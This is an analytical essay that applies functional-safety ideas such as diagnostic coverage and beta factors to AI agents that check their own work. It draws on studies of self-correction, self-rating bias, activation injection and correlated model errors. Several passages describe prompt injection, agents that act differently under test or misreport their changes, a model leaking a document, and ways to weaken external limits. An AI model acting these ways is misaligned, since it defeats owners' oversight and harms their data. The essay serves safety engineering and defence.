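Suppose a complex controller fails once in 1,000 demands, and a simple monitor, which does nothing but close the valve above 10 bar, has a 1% chance of containing a fault. The system then fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Using a second complex controller instead of the monitor, also with one failure in 1,000 demands, would reduce this to one in a million only if the two controllers failed independently. If their failures overlapped as completely as those of programs 8 and 20, the second controller would bring no improvement.

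The 1% figure is the weak point because it can't be checked against records. It means that about one in a hundred monitors developed and verified in this way would contain a fault that matters, and nobody has records of enough such monitors to measure the proportion. The figure has to come from judgement, supported by formal proof, review and failure-free testing. That judgement is credible for a few lines of code that compare a pressure with a limit, but much less credible for a program whose developers cannot fully explain its behaviour.

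A perfect monitor also does only what its specification requires. If there is a chance q that the specification is wrong in a way that defeats both channels, the limit on the system's failure probability becomes q + (1 − q) × p_A × p_B. With a q of one in 1,000, the example's result rises from one failure in 100,000 demands to about one in 1,000, so the monitor adds almost nothing. Littlewood and Rushby allow for such shared doubts. They treat needless action by the monitor as a separate risk, because a monitor that wrongly shuts down an aircraft's engine can cause an accident.

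## What tests show about AI agents that check themselves

Confidence in Littlewood and Rushby's monitor comes from its simplicity. An AI agent's self-checks run on the same large model that does the agent's work, so confidence in them has to come from tests.

A test result is comparable to diagnostic coverage only if it gives the share of dangerous mistakes that the agent caught. False alarms must be counted separately, in cases where nothing was wrong. Researchers have published many figures similar to these two, but few that measure the same things.

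### How often a deployed agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons for stopping were:

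| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

These figures describe how often and why the agent stops, but they don't measure coverage, the share of necessary stops it makes. Suppose an agent should stop in 50 of 1,000 tasks and stops in 100, a stopping rate of 10%. If 45 of those stops were necessary, its coverage is 90% and it stopped needlessly 55 times. If only 5 were necessary, its coverage is 10% and it stopped needlessly 95 times. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

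In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in some of those cases the agent should probably have asked first. But users can only correct mistakes they notice, and experienced users let the agent run without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions. Mistakes that neither the user nor the agent noticed aren't counted. Claude also classified the stops and interruptions, so its own misunderstandings may have affected the results.

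### Mistakes planted in a model's own answer

When researchers plant the mistakes in a test, they know how many there are to find. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested language models by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then had to continue. Only the label marking who wrote the text differed.

The 14 models in the main test were openly available and did not use a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. They received three sets of tasks: 286 trivial ones, such as naming the letter after A, 1,313 multi-step maths problems with one faulty step, and 448 maths problems with errors that language models had really made. On average, the models reached the right answer this often:

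| Where the mistake appeared | Trivial tasks | Multi-step maths | Maths with real model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| In the model's own answer | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| In the model's own answer, followed by the word "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

Tsui summarises the gap between the first two rows as a blind spot:

Blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own answer / share corrected in the user's message)

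For the multi-step problems, the blind spot is 1 − 0.183/0.881, or 79%. The average over all models and tasks is 64.5%. Subtracting the blind spot from 100% does not give coverage, because a model that corrected only 10% of mistakes in each place would have a blind spot of zero and still miss nine in ten.

The second row of the table is much closer to a measure of coverage, because it gives the share of known mistakes that the models dealt with. All three averages are below 60%, the lowest level in IEC's tables. They probably understate detection a little, since a model that notices a mistake but miscalculates the correction counts as having failed.

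Results for individual models depended heavily on the kind of mistake. Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, corrected 98% of the mistakes in the trivial tasks but 24% and 26% in the other two sets. By the sample-size rule for fault injection, its 279 catches out of 286 in the trivial tasks would support a claim of 90% coverage, but not 99%. That claim would apply only to trivial mistakes, just as a test of a controller's memory covers only memory faults.

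Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the blind spot, so the models could often find the error but did not do so without the prompt. Crediting an agent for this technique would be premature because every task in the benchmark contains a mistake, so the results cannot show how often "Wait" leads a model to abandon a correct answer.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Six of them reached the right answer in 71% to 91% of cases, averaged over the three sets, and only DeepSeek-R1 exceeded 90%. That average gives trivial tasks the same weight as difficult ones, whereas coverage weights each kind of failure by how often it occurs. Tsui attributes the reasoning models' advantage to their training data, which contains a lot of text in which a writer corrects a mistake. The data used to train ordinary models contains almost none. Training a small model on 5,306 examples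 of such text reduced its blind spot by 76%.

#### Planted mistakes and natural ones

Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models corrected only 4% to 11% of them. One of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, had corrected 90% of the planted mistakes in multi-step maths when they appeared in the user's message, but corrected only 5% to 6% of its own mistakes.

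The likely reason is that planted mistakes are often in problems the model can solve, while its natural mistakes occur where it lacks the necessary knowledge. Some of the problems were also very hard, but even without the two most difficult collections, the share of maths errors corrected rose only to between 10% and 13%, still far below 90%. Larger models may do better, but a developer who tests an agent only with planted mistakes could greatly overestimate its coverage.

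### How a model rates its own actions

Agents often have to decide whether an action they have just taken, or are about to take, is acceptable. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied this with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The newest, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025. The researchers asked each model to rate actions from 0 to 10 for correctness or risk, in three formats:

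- in a new conversation, where the action appears as a proposal of unknown origin;
- in a follow-up question, after the model has produced the action;
- in the same reply in which the model produces the action.

Models tended to rate the same action more favorably in the second and third formats, though not in every combination of model and task. Just telling a model that it had written the action made little difference, typically less than half a point. The bias arose when the conversation itself implied that the model was the author.

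In one test, models wrote patches for real software problems and then rated them, and automated tests established which patches worked. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a better rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.99 when the models gave their ratings in a new conversation, 0.92 when they answered a follow-up question, and 0.89 when they rated the patch in the same reply.

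AUROC is not coverage either, because coverage depends on the rating below which the agent rejects a patch. A strict limit catches more bad patches and rejects more good ones. To get a rough idea of the consequences, assume that the ratings of working and failing patches follow two bell curves of equal width. The limit can then be set to reject a chosen share of the working patches:

| Format | AUROC | Failing patches caught, with 5% false alarms | Failing patches caught, with 1% false alarms |
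|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | 95% | 83% |
| Follow-up question | 0.92 | 63% | 37% |
| Same reply | 0.89 | 54% | 28% |

The last two columns are calculated from that assumption, not measured. They suggest that a seemingly modest fall in AUROC can move a check from above the 90% step to below the 60% step, even if the model stays the same.

The second experiment tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in the material it works on. Khullar and colleagues put comments that encouraged unsafe programming into program code and kept only the cases in which the model obeyed, so every patch had a security flaw and the model should have rejected it. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that the model had written it. Coverage cannot be calculated from that ratio alone. For example, it would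 fall from 98% to 90% if approvals rose from 2% to 10%, but from 90% to 50% if approvals rose from 10% to 50%.

In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the document. The reverse also happened, but five to ten times less often.

A developer could easily overlook the problem, because AUROC stayed at 0.99 in all three formats when the patches came from another model. They may test a self-check on a fixed collection of examples, measure excellent performance, set the rejection limit based on that result, and then deploy an agent that misses many of its own bad patches.

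More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. The two experiments measured different abilities, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the benchmark results for reasoning models. In *Self-Correction Bench*, nobody asked the models to check anything, and reasoning models seem to have an advantage because they check their steps as they work. Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge a finished action. Reasoning may help a model catch errors as it works without making it less biased when it judges the result.

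Moving the check to a new conversation is a simple remedy, though it requires extra computing. It removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but the same model still does the checking, with the same gaps in its knowledge. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in an agent that has worked for hours is unknown.

### Faults planted inside the model

A planted mistake changes the text that a model reads. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the model's internal state instead, which is closer to flipping a bit in a controller's memory. Lindsey works at Anthropic and tested its Claude models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a large set of numbers called activations. The main experiment had three steps:

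1. Record the activations when someone asks the model about a word, such as "dust", and subtract the average for other words. What remains is a pattern that represents the concept.
2. Add this pattern to the activations in one layer while asking the model whether it detects an injected thought.
3. Count a success only if the model says yes, names the concept before mentioning it in any other way, and gives a coherent answer.

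With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials without an injection, the publicly released models never reported one, so their false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

The 20% figure cannot be compared with the 60%, 90% and 99% levels of diagnostic coverage, because it measures detection of planted concepts rather than dangerous failures, and only at the layer and injection strength that worked best. Real faults would also occur where the model is less sensitive. However, the test was stricter than a self-check needs to be, since it required models to identify the injected concept and a self-check only has to raise an alarm. Some models may have detected injections that they could not identify.

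The wording of the question strongly affected the results. In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a thought. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Claude Opus 4.1 answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection showed any sign of recognising the concept.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found an even stronger effect in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model reported 0.3% of injected concepts by default, but 39.9% after being given a document arguing that AI systems can examine their own states. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even when the model denied an injection, its middle layers showed signs of detection that faded in the last ones. The equivalent in a controller would be a self-check that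 detects a fault but fails to send an alarm to the control room.

#### What the test gives away

The prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study, also tells the model how often to expect a fault, stating that half of all trials contain an injected thought. Faults in service are much rarer, so with the same detection and false-alarm rates, a larger share of alarms would be false.

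Suppose a self-check detects 40% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy cases. If half of all cases are faulty, 98% of its alarms are genuine, but if one case in 1,000 is faulty, only 4% are. A model that assigns a low probability to faults may also be less likely to report one, which could lower its detection rate.

A model may recognise a planted fault as foreign. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. This is useful if someone tampers with an agent's output, but it complicates testing. An agent might reject a planted mistake because it doesn't resemble its own work, yet accept the same kind of mistake when it makes one itself. A controller's memory test doesn't have this problem, because a stuck bit is the same whether wear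 or an engineer caused it.

Lindsey then injected the concept of bread into the activations that preceded the inserted word. This time the model accepted "bread" as intentional and gave a reason for saying it, because the injection had altered the record that the check relied on. In the effective-coverage formula, this counts as a fault that stops the self-check from detecting it. Because the experiment planted the fault on purpose, it cannot show what share of naturally occurring faults have the same effect.

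### False alarms vary from model to model

*Did you lie?* (2026) measures how often models admit to habits that nobody trained them to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Each model answered 40 questions on each of four habits:

| Model | False confessions out of 160 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4 | 2.5% |

Some of the answers labeled "false" may be true confessions, because language models sometimes invent citations without being trained to. Even so, the difference between 31 and 1 is too large for a developer to assume that one model's false-alarm rate applies to another.

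The false alarm rate can also differ between versions of the same model. Lindsey tested variants of the Claude models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests. Unlike the released versions, some of these variants often reported injected thoughts when there were none. Both versions were built from the same underlying model and differed only in their later training. A company that retrains its agent every few months would therefore have to measure both the false alarm rate and the detection rate again each time.

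### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If a model is a poor judge of its own work, a developer can have a different model check it. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, the value of the check then depends on whether the two models fail on the same cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

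These percentages are not beta factors, which would give the share of one model's failures on which the other fails too. Kim and colleagues start with questions on which both have already failed, and then ask whether the wrong answers match. Two invented pairs of models show the difference. Each model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both get wrong | 10 | 80 |
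| Questions on which both give the same wrong answer | 6 | 48 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 60% |
| Beta factor | 10% | 80% |
| Share of the first model's mistakes that a comparison reveals | 94% | 52% |
| Alarms when the first model is right | 90 | 20 |

Agreement on wrong answers still matters, because a comparison misses a mistake only when both models fail and their answers match. With β for the beta factor and a for the agreement when both are wrong, the comparison's coverage is therefore:

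DC = 1 − β × a

With 60% agreement, a comparison reaches 90% coverage only if β is below about 17%, and 99% coverage only if β is below 1.7%. The published agreement rates are not enough to show whether real pairs of models meet those limits.

Two models on the second leaderboard, one from Google and one from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Buying the agent and its checker from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they are independent.

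#### Counts of joint failures

Other tests count how often many models fail on the same question, which is closer to what a beta factor measures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed on 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If each model had failed independently on 60% of the questions, the chance of finding even one such question would have been less than 1 in 10,000. Some of the 160 were presumably very hard, and the answer key may have been wrong for a few.

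*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a more recent benchmark, gives enough figures to calculate a rough beta factor for a whole group of models. Here that is the share of questions the best model got wrong that every other model also got wrong. The best model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best model therefore failed on 9.5% of questions and all the models failed together on 1.6%, which gives a beta factor of about 17%. On the questions they got wrong, the models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Using that figure as the beta factor would greatly overstate how often the whole group fails together.

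A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best model alone, because many models gave the same wrong answer and outvoted the few that were right. Raising an alarm whenever any model disagreed with the best one would work better for detecting mistakes. It would catch at least 83% of the best model's mistakes, because at least one other model answered that share of those questions correctly. But it would also go off whenever any other model erred on a question the best one had answered correctly, which could make it useless in practice.

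#### One model as the judge of another

Many developers ask a second model to grade the agent's work instead of comparing two answers. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. This effect was stronger for models from the same company. The judge also underrated models more accurate than itself because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A judge weaker than the agent can therefore miss mistakes they share and flag correct work as wrong.

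In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) developed a more refined measure of similarity. According to Kim and colleagues, it corrects for the fact that two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities a model assigns to all the options, not only its final choice. Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models similar to themselves and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. As models improve and make fewer mistakes, a second model may therefore catch a smaller share of those that remain.

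All these results on shared mistakes come from tests with a fixed list of possible answers. An agent that edits files or sends messages can go wrong in many more ways, so two models that both fail would probably make the same mistake less often. Comparing their work would also be harder, because two correct solutions to a programming task can look very different. Treating every difference as a fault would reject most good work, and using a third model to judge whether the differences matter would make the result depend on that model's mistakes too.

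## What a claim for an AI agent's self-monitoring would have to show

Mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. A developer who wants credit for an agent's self-checks therefore has to work from general AI guidance and the rules for ordinary self-checks.

### What the standards provide for AI

The main guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report better known by its number, TR 5469. It offers information and sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the identical Indian edition. TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes:

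| Class | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| I | Develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards |
| II | Meet those standards in part and close the gap with additional methods |
| III | Neither, because nobody knew an adequate set of methods when the report came out |

A second scale describes what the AI is for:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically |
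| A2 | Part of the safety system without making its decisions, for example as a diagnostic |
| B1 and B2 | A development tool only, for functions that do (B1) or do not (B2) decide automatically |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because the two are sufficiently separate |

An agent's self-check fits Level A2 if it only warns a person, but is closer to Level A1 if it blocks an action, because it then makes a decision automatically. TR 5469 adds that a diagnostic's rating can change with its role, since safety may depend on it heavily or hardly at all.

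The class is a bigger obstacle than the level. Parts of one AI system can belong to different classes. Ordinary program libraries may be Class I, while the deep learning model that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III. An agent with one narrow job might reach Class II if its developer can define the job and test it thoroughly. Class III is the more realistic assumption for an agent that accepts any task a user types, and the report offers no adequate methods for Class III at any level from A1 to C. At those levels, the model is also allowed to learn only during development, which rules out an agent that keeps learning from its users.

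#### Guidance on monitors

In one design that TR 5469 describes, a monitor watches for unsafe actions and switches to a safe fallback, such as a simpler controller or a power cut. The monitor can use AI, but developers then have to justify the design by the monitor's independence from the system it watches. An agent that checks itself would have trouble showing that independence, because the model that made the mistake also looks for it.

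The report names four points for developers of monitors to consider:

- which faults the monitor detects;
- how those faults show up while the system is running;
- how well different monitors perform in benchmark tests;
- what intervention follows, and whether it avoids the hazard.

These resemble the rules for a controller's self-check, but the section on monitors gives no numbers, so it has no equivalent of the 60%, 90% and 99% ceilings.

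A monitor can examine the system's inputs, its outputs or its internal signals, including the model's confidence in its answer. TR 5469 warns that classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, often give wrong answers with high confidence. This can happen with unfamiliar data or after a small change to familiar data. If agents behave the same way, an agent that stops only when it is unsure won't stop for some of its worst mistakes.

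For redundant AI systems, the report recommends diversity, for example in teams, training data, hardware and self-checking methods. It also suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, but a sample without such failures only puts an upper limit on their share.

#### The successor and the third edition

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. A joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it, according to BSI, the British standards body. Part 1 contains requirements intended for use with functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body. Part 2 contains guidance, and Part 3 contains examples. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, closed on 11 April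 2026.

The third edition of IEC 61508 leaves most of the subject to that specification. According to IEC's summary of the final draft of Part 1, the requirements on AI, human factors and security apply only to hazard and risk analysis, and the draft otherwise refers to outside guidance. The summary cites specific clauses on human factors and security, but none on AI.

The 2025 voting draft had a broader scope than this suggests. It applied the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software if the developer also meets TS 22440. If the final text keeps this rule and the third edition is published before TS 22440, developers of Class II software will have to wait for TS 22440. The draft did not extend the standard to Class III software, although a note allowed engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs it. A company could then truthfully advertise SIL 3 hardware for its agent,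 but that rating would give no assurance about the agent's decisions.

Anton Alexeev, a safety engineer at Gofore, expects AI to be ready for such uses around the time an app can reliably tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. He also considers it an open question how much statistical testing is enough.

### The demands, rule by rule

Until a standard sets requirements for an AI agent's self-monitoring, the rules for a controller's self-check can serve as a provisional list. The last column below is a judgement based on published tests and on how agents work today.

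| Rule | What the developer would have to show | What an agent could show today |
|---|---|---|
| Listed failure modes | Every way the agent could cause the harm in question | A usable list for a narrow job with few permitted commands, but none for a general agent |
| Measured coverage | The share of the agent's own dangerous mistakes that the check stops, with false alarms counted separately | Results for planted mistakes and short tasks, but few for natural mistakes, which models have caught much less often |
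| Timely safe response | A stop before the harm occurs, in a state that is safe | Good evidence where software can hold or reverse the action, little for sent messages or payments |
| Type B limits | A design that stays safe even if the coverage figure is too high | Complex equipment with no second channel, which gets the strictest limits |
| Checks on the check | Regular tests that reveal a check that no longer works | Planted test cases, which the agent may recognise as foreign |
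| Independence | Few causes that defeat both the action and the check | Very little, since both use the same model and usually the same conversation |
| Development evidence | Methods that justify confidence in the design | Records of training and testing, but no accepted scale for grading them |
| Renewed evidence | New results after each model update | Automated tests within days, but records from real use only after months |
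| Outside assessor | A judgement by people independent of the developer | An outside review, but without a finished standard to assess against |

As with a controller, the coverage figure depends on the list of failure modes. TR 5469 suggests starting from the hazard analysis. For each hazard, testers should check whether the test data include it, cover its reasonable variations and contain enough examples, and whether the system's answers stay the same when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

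For an agent that maintains a customer database, the hazards might include deleting the wrong records, running a correct command on the live database instead of the test copy, and overwriting good data with bad. The variations would include vague requests, misleading table names and contradictory instructions. A developer could work through such a list for one database, but nobody could do so for everything users may ask of a general agent.

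The rule that a self-check should run 100 times as often as demands arrive needs some adaptation for an agent. A controller's self-check looks for a broken part before the part has to act, so it usually has hours or months. An agent's dangerous mistake is the action itself, so there is no interval between the fault and the demand, and the rule does not help as it stands.

The claim must also account for the process safety time, the time available to prevent harm. If a deletion takes effect at once and nobody can undo it, the agent has to run the check before it sends the command. If the database keeps deleted records for seven days, a check that runs an hour later may still be soon enough to save the data, but not to prevent an outage during that hour.

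Stopping also has to be safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records from one table to another may leave some customers in both tables and others in neither. Many databases can group commands into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. The database then provides a safe state to return to without relying on the agent's judgement.

Renewing evidence after a change is a heavier burden for agents than for controllers because it would be needed more often. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification, as the behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. It also recommends a careful analysis of the risks when developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Compression can alter the agent's mistakes, its self-checks or both. The principle of renewing evidence is already familiar, since IEC's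 draft of Part 3 has a separate clause on software modification.

### A worked claim

Suppose an agent performs 1,000 database tasks a day and attempts a destructive change in 1 of every 1,000. Its self-check stops 90% of such changes in the developer's tests. These figures are illustrative.

In theory, the self-check reduces destructive changes from 10 in 10,000 tasks to 1, but it can miss errors caused by the agent misreading its instructions. If the agent takes "remove inactive customers" to mean everyone who has not bought anything this month, it will delete the wrong customers' records, then check the deletion against the same misreading and find nothing wrong.

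Let c be the share of destructive changes with such a shared cause. The self-check stops none of these and 90% of the rest, so the remaining rate per task is:

0.001 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.1]

| Share of failures with a shared cause (c) | Effective coverage | Destructive changes per 10,000 tasks | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.0 | 10 days |
| 10% | 81% | 1.9 | 5.3 days |
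| 50% | 45% | 5.5 | 1.8 days |
| 90% | 9% | 9.1 | 1.1 days |

If half of the failures are shared, the self-check prevents fewer than half of the destructive changes. If 90% are shared, it prevents so few that the owner would hardly notice a difference.

No published test measures c for an agent working on a database. The gap Tsui found between planted and natural mistakes in a small Qwen model would imply a c of about 94%. That is probably too pessimistic for a current agent, but it shows that a nominal 90% is compatible with the last row of the table.

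A developer can avoid estimating c by measuring coverage on the agent's natural mistakes, which already include the shared ones. Under the sample-size rule for fault injection, a claim of 90% coverage needs 29 mistakes, all of them stopped. At one mistake per 1,000 tasks, that takes about 29,000 tasks, or a month of normal use. A claim of 99% needs 299 mistakes, which takes about ten months. A developer who replaces the model every three months will never collect enough evidence on one model to support the 99% claim.

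Testing on a copy of the database would be faster. TR 5469 supports making rare but serious events more common in test data than they are in service. The testers would need tasks that lead the agent to make its own mistakes, since planting mistakes would bring back the original problem. They would also have to find every destructive change by comparing the database before and after each task, without relying on the agent's account.

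#### False stops and the safe failure fraction

If the self-check also stops 1% of harmless tasks, the owner gets about ten needless questions a day. If half of the failures are shared, the owner gets a justified question only about once every two days, or one for every 22 needless ones. The owner may start to say yes to all of them without reading them, as plant staff learn to ignore false alarms.

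The safe failure fraction (SFF) would reward those needless stops, because it counts false trips as safe failures. In the worst row of the table, 10,000 tasks produce about 100 needless stops, 0.9 destructive changes that the self-check catches and 9.1 that it misses:

SFF = (100 + 0.9) / (100 + 0.9 + 9.1) = 92%

For a single channel of complex equipment, that safe failure fraction (SFF) would permit up to SIL 2, even though the self-check catches only 9% of the dangerous mistakes. The standard does not allow this calculation for design faults, but the example shows why anyone adapting the rules to agents should adopt the limit on undetected failures and not SFF.

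By that measure, even the best row falls far short of even the lowest SIL. One destructive change every ten days is about 0.004 per hour, while SIL 1 permits at most 0.00001 per hour for a function in frequent use. The comparison is loose because SILs mainly concern harm to people and the environment, though the draft third edition accepts that companies may also use the standard to protect equipment or products where a failure could have serious economic consequences.

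### Objections to the comparison

**An agent's mistakes are systematic**, and diagnostic coverage leaves out systematic mistakes. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a trade article on a new standard for AI in road vehicles, notes that fault injection and coverage calculations do not apply cleanly to machine learning. A neural network's failures depend on its training data and on situations nobody anticipated, and it has no source code to audit in the usual sense.

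The best reply is that tasks arrive unpredictably, so a fixed agent still has a failure rate for a particular mix of tasks, just as Knight and Leveson's programs had one for random inputs. TR 5469 takes this view and accepts a statistical limit on the error rate, provided the test data sufficiently resemble the data in service. According to Embedded Computing Design, ISO 8800 also requires evidence that the system behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions.

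This reply is sound, but an agent's failure rate applies only to one version, one set of permissions and one kind of work. If the owner of the customer database gives the agent access to the payroll, the old rate no longer applies, even though the agent has not changed.

Randomness in the agent's output does little to help. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so an agent may make a mistake in one run and not in the next. Running the task twice and comparing the results can catch such a mistake, but not one that the agent makes every time because it misunderstands what the database column means.

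**The model does not hold for a system that conceals its faults.** Unlike a controller with a stuck memory cell, an agent might check its work carefully when a task looks like a test and carelessly otherwise. It might also report that it changed nothing when it did. Tests could then show 95% coverage when coverage in service is 50%, and a larger sample would make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

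One reply is that the calculation can account for concealment, because a false report is one more failure that disables both the function and its check, and so increases c. The developer can measure this from outside the agent. The database log records each change regardless of what the agent reports, so an auditor can compare the log with the agent's reports for a random sample of tasks.

That answer keeps the formula usable only if the evidence comes from records that the agent cannot alter and from tests that it cannot distinguish from real work. The second condition is hard to verify. Even if the agent conceals nothing, training it on the tests for its self-check can make the evidence misleading, because a better score may mean only that it has learned the tests. TR 5469 recommends keeping training and test data independent, if necessary by assigning the tests to a separate team or organisation.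 An agent's own reports can still alert its owner to a problem, but they should not count as proof that problems are rare.

**The standards leave out malevolent action**, and their failure rates describe only accidents. An attacker who hides instructions in a document that the agent reads can look for words that make a deletion seem necessary and harmless. For those tasks c is close to 100%, and the average from ordinary use does not predict it. If 20 in every 10,000 tasks included such a document and the attack always worked, destructive changes would rise from 1 to about 21 per 10,000 tasks, with no change in the agent or its test results.

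The omission is only partial, because IEC's draft of Part 1 requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis. If a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable threat, they have to protect the system against it in every relevant phase of its life. The draft refers to separate security standards for the methods. BSI's description of TS 22440 also mentions general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

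This division of labour works for a controller in a locked cabinet, where security engineers can concentrate on keeping attackers out, but it works less well for an agent whose job is to read text from strangers. The attack arrives as ordinary input, so the security measure and the safety check have to be assessed together. The division also leaves a gap if the agent itself acts against its owner's wishes, because the draft's wording on unauthorised persons is aimed at outsiders and the agent is an authorised user of the database. In both cases, a safeguard that works regardless of why a command was issued is more useful than one that depends on the agent's judgement.

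### Crediting an external limit instead

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by claiming credit for a check that is simpler than the agent. For example, the database can refuse certain commands from the agent's account, such as deleting a table or changing more than 100 records at once, unless a person approves them. This rule does not use the user's request as an input, so the agent cannot pass on a misunderstanding of that request. The rule is simple enough to inspect line by line, which makes it a candidate for the "possibly perfect" monitor.

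TR 5469 supports this order of work. It favours an architecture that can tolerate an AI failure over one that relies only on improving the AI. Where testing is difficult, it suggests changing the design to separate the risk from the AI's influence, which in effect moves the AI to Usage Level C. That level covers AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to reaching an acceptable risk. The example given is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act.

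The agent's self-monitoring fits this description. When it notices a mistake, the external limit does not have to act, and when it misses one, the limit is still there. Suppose the limit fails to stop 1 in 1,000 of the destructive commands that it is meant to recognise. Testers could support that figure with about 3,000 representative forbidden commands, all refused. With the self-check at 50% shared failures, the results per million tasks are:

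| Arrangement | Expected destructive changes | Changes to assume in the safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check only | 550 | 1,000 |
| Limit that recognises every kind of destructive change | 1 | 1 |
| Limit that recognises 90% of them | 101 | 101 |
| The same limit and the self-check | 56 | 101 |

The last row assumes that the self-check works as well on changes the limit recognises as on those it does not. The owner benefits from the self-check, but the claim remains valid even if the check stops working after an update.

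The third row shows the weakness of external limits. A rule against deleting tables or changing many records at once will still let the agent write wrong prices into 50 records. If one destructive change in ten is of a kind the rule does not recognise, the limit lets through about as many destructive changes as a self-check with 90% coverage and no shared failures. The limit's advantage is that people can find the gap by reading the rule, and they can often close it. For instance, they might let the agent write only to a copy and have the owner compare it with the original before accepting it.

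Stricter limits also make the agent less useful. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on an AI component can restrict it so much that it behaves like the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. An agent that needs approval for every change saves its owner little work. Self-monitoring is useful here even without safety credit, because if the agent notices a doubtful command and corrects it before sending it, nobody has to deal with a refusal.

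In TR 5469's table, Class III technology has no adequate methods at Level C either and is allowed only at Level D, so moving to Level C is not enough by itself. The developer therefore has to show that the agent cannot weaken the limit by changing its own permissions, using an administrator's password or persuading a second agent with wider rights to run the command. The limit should also be adequate even if the agent's self-check never works.

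That last condition is hard to meet because a reasoning model checks its steps as it goes, and nobody can switch this off to see how often it would otherwise attempt a destructive change. If the developer measures one attempt per 1,000 tasks with the model running normally, the figure already reflects the benefit of self-monitoring, and a safety claim based on it includes credit for self-monitoring without anyone noticing. A cautious developer would assume a higher rate. If an update made the agent attempt destructive changes ten times as often, a limit that recognised them all but failed to block 1 in 1,000 would let through 10 per million tasks instead of 1.

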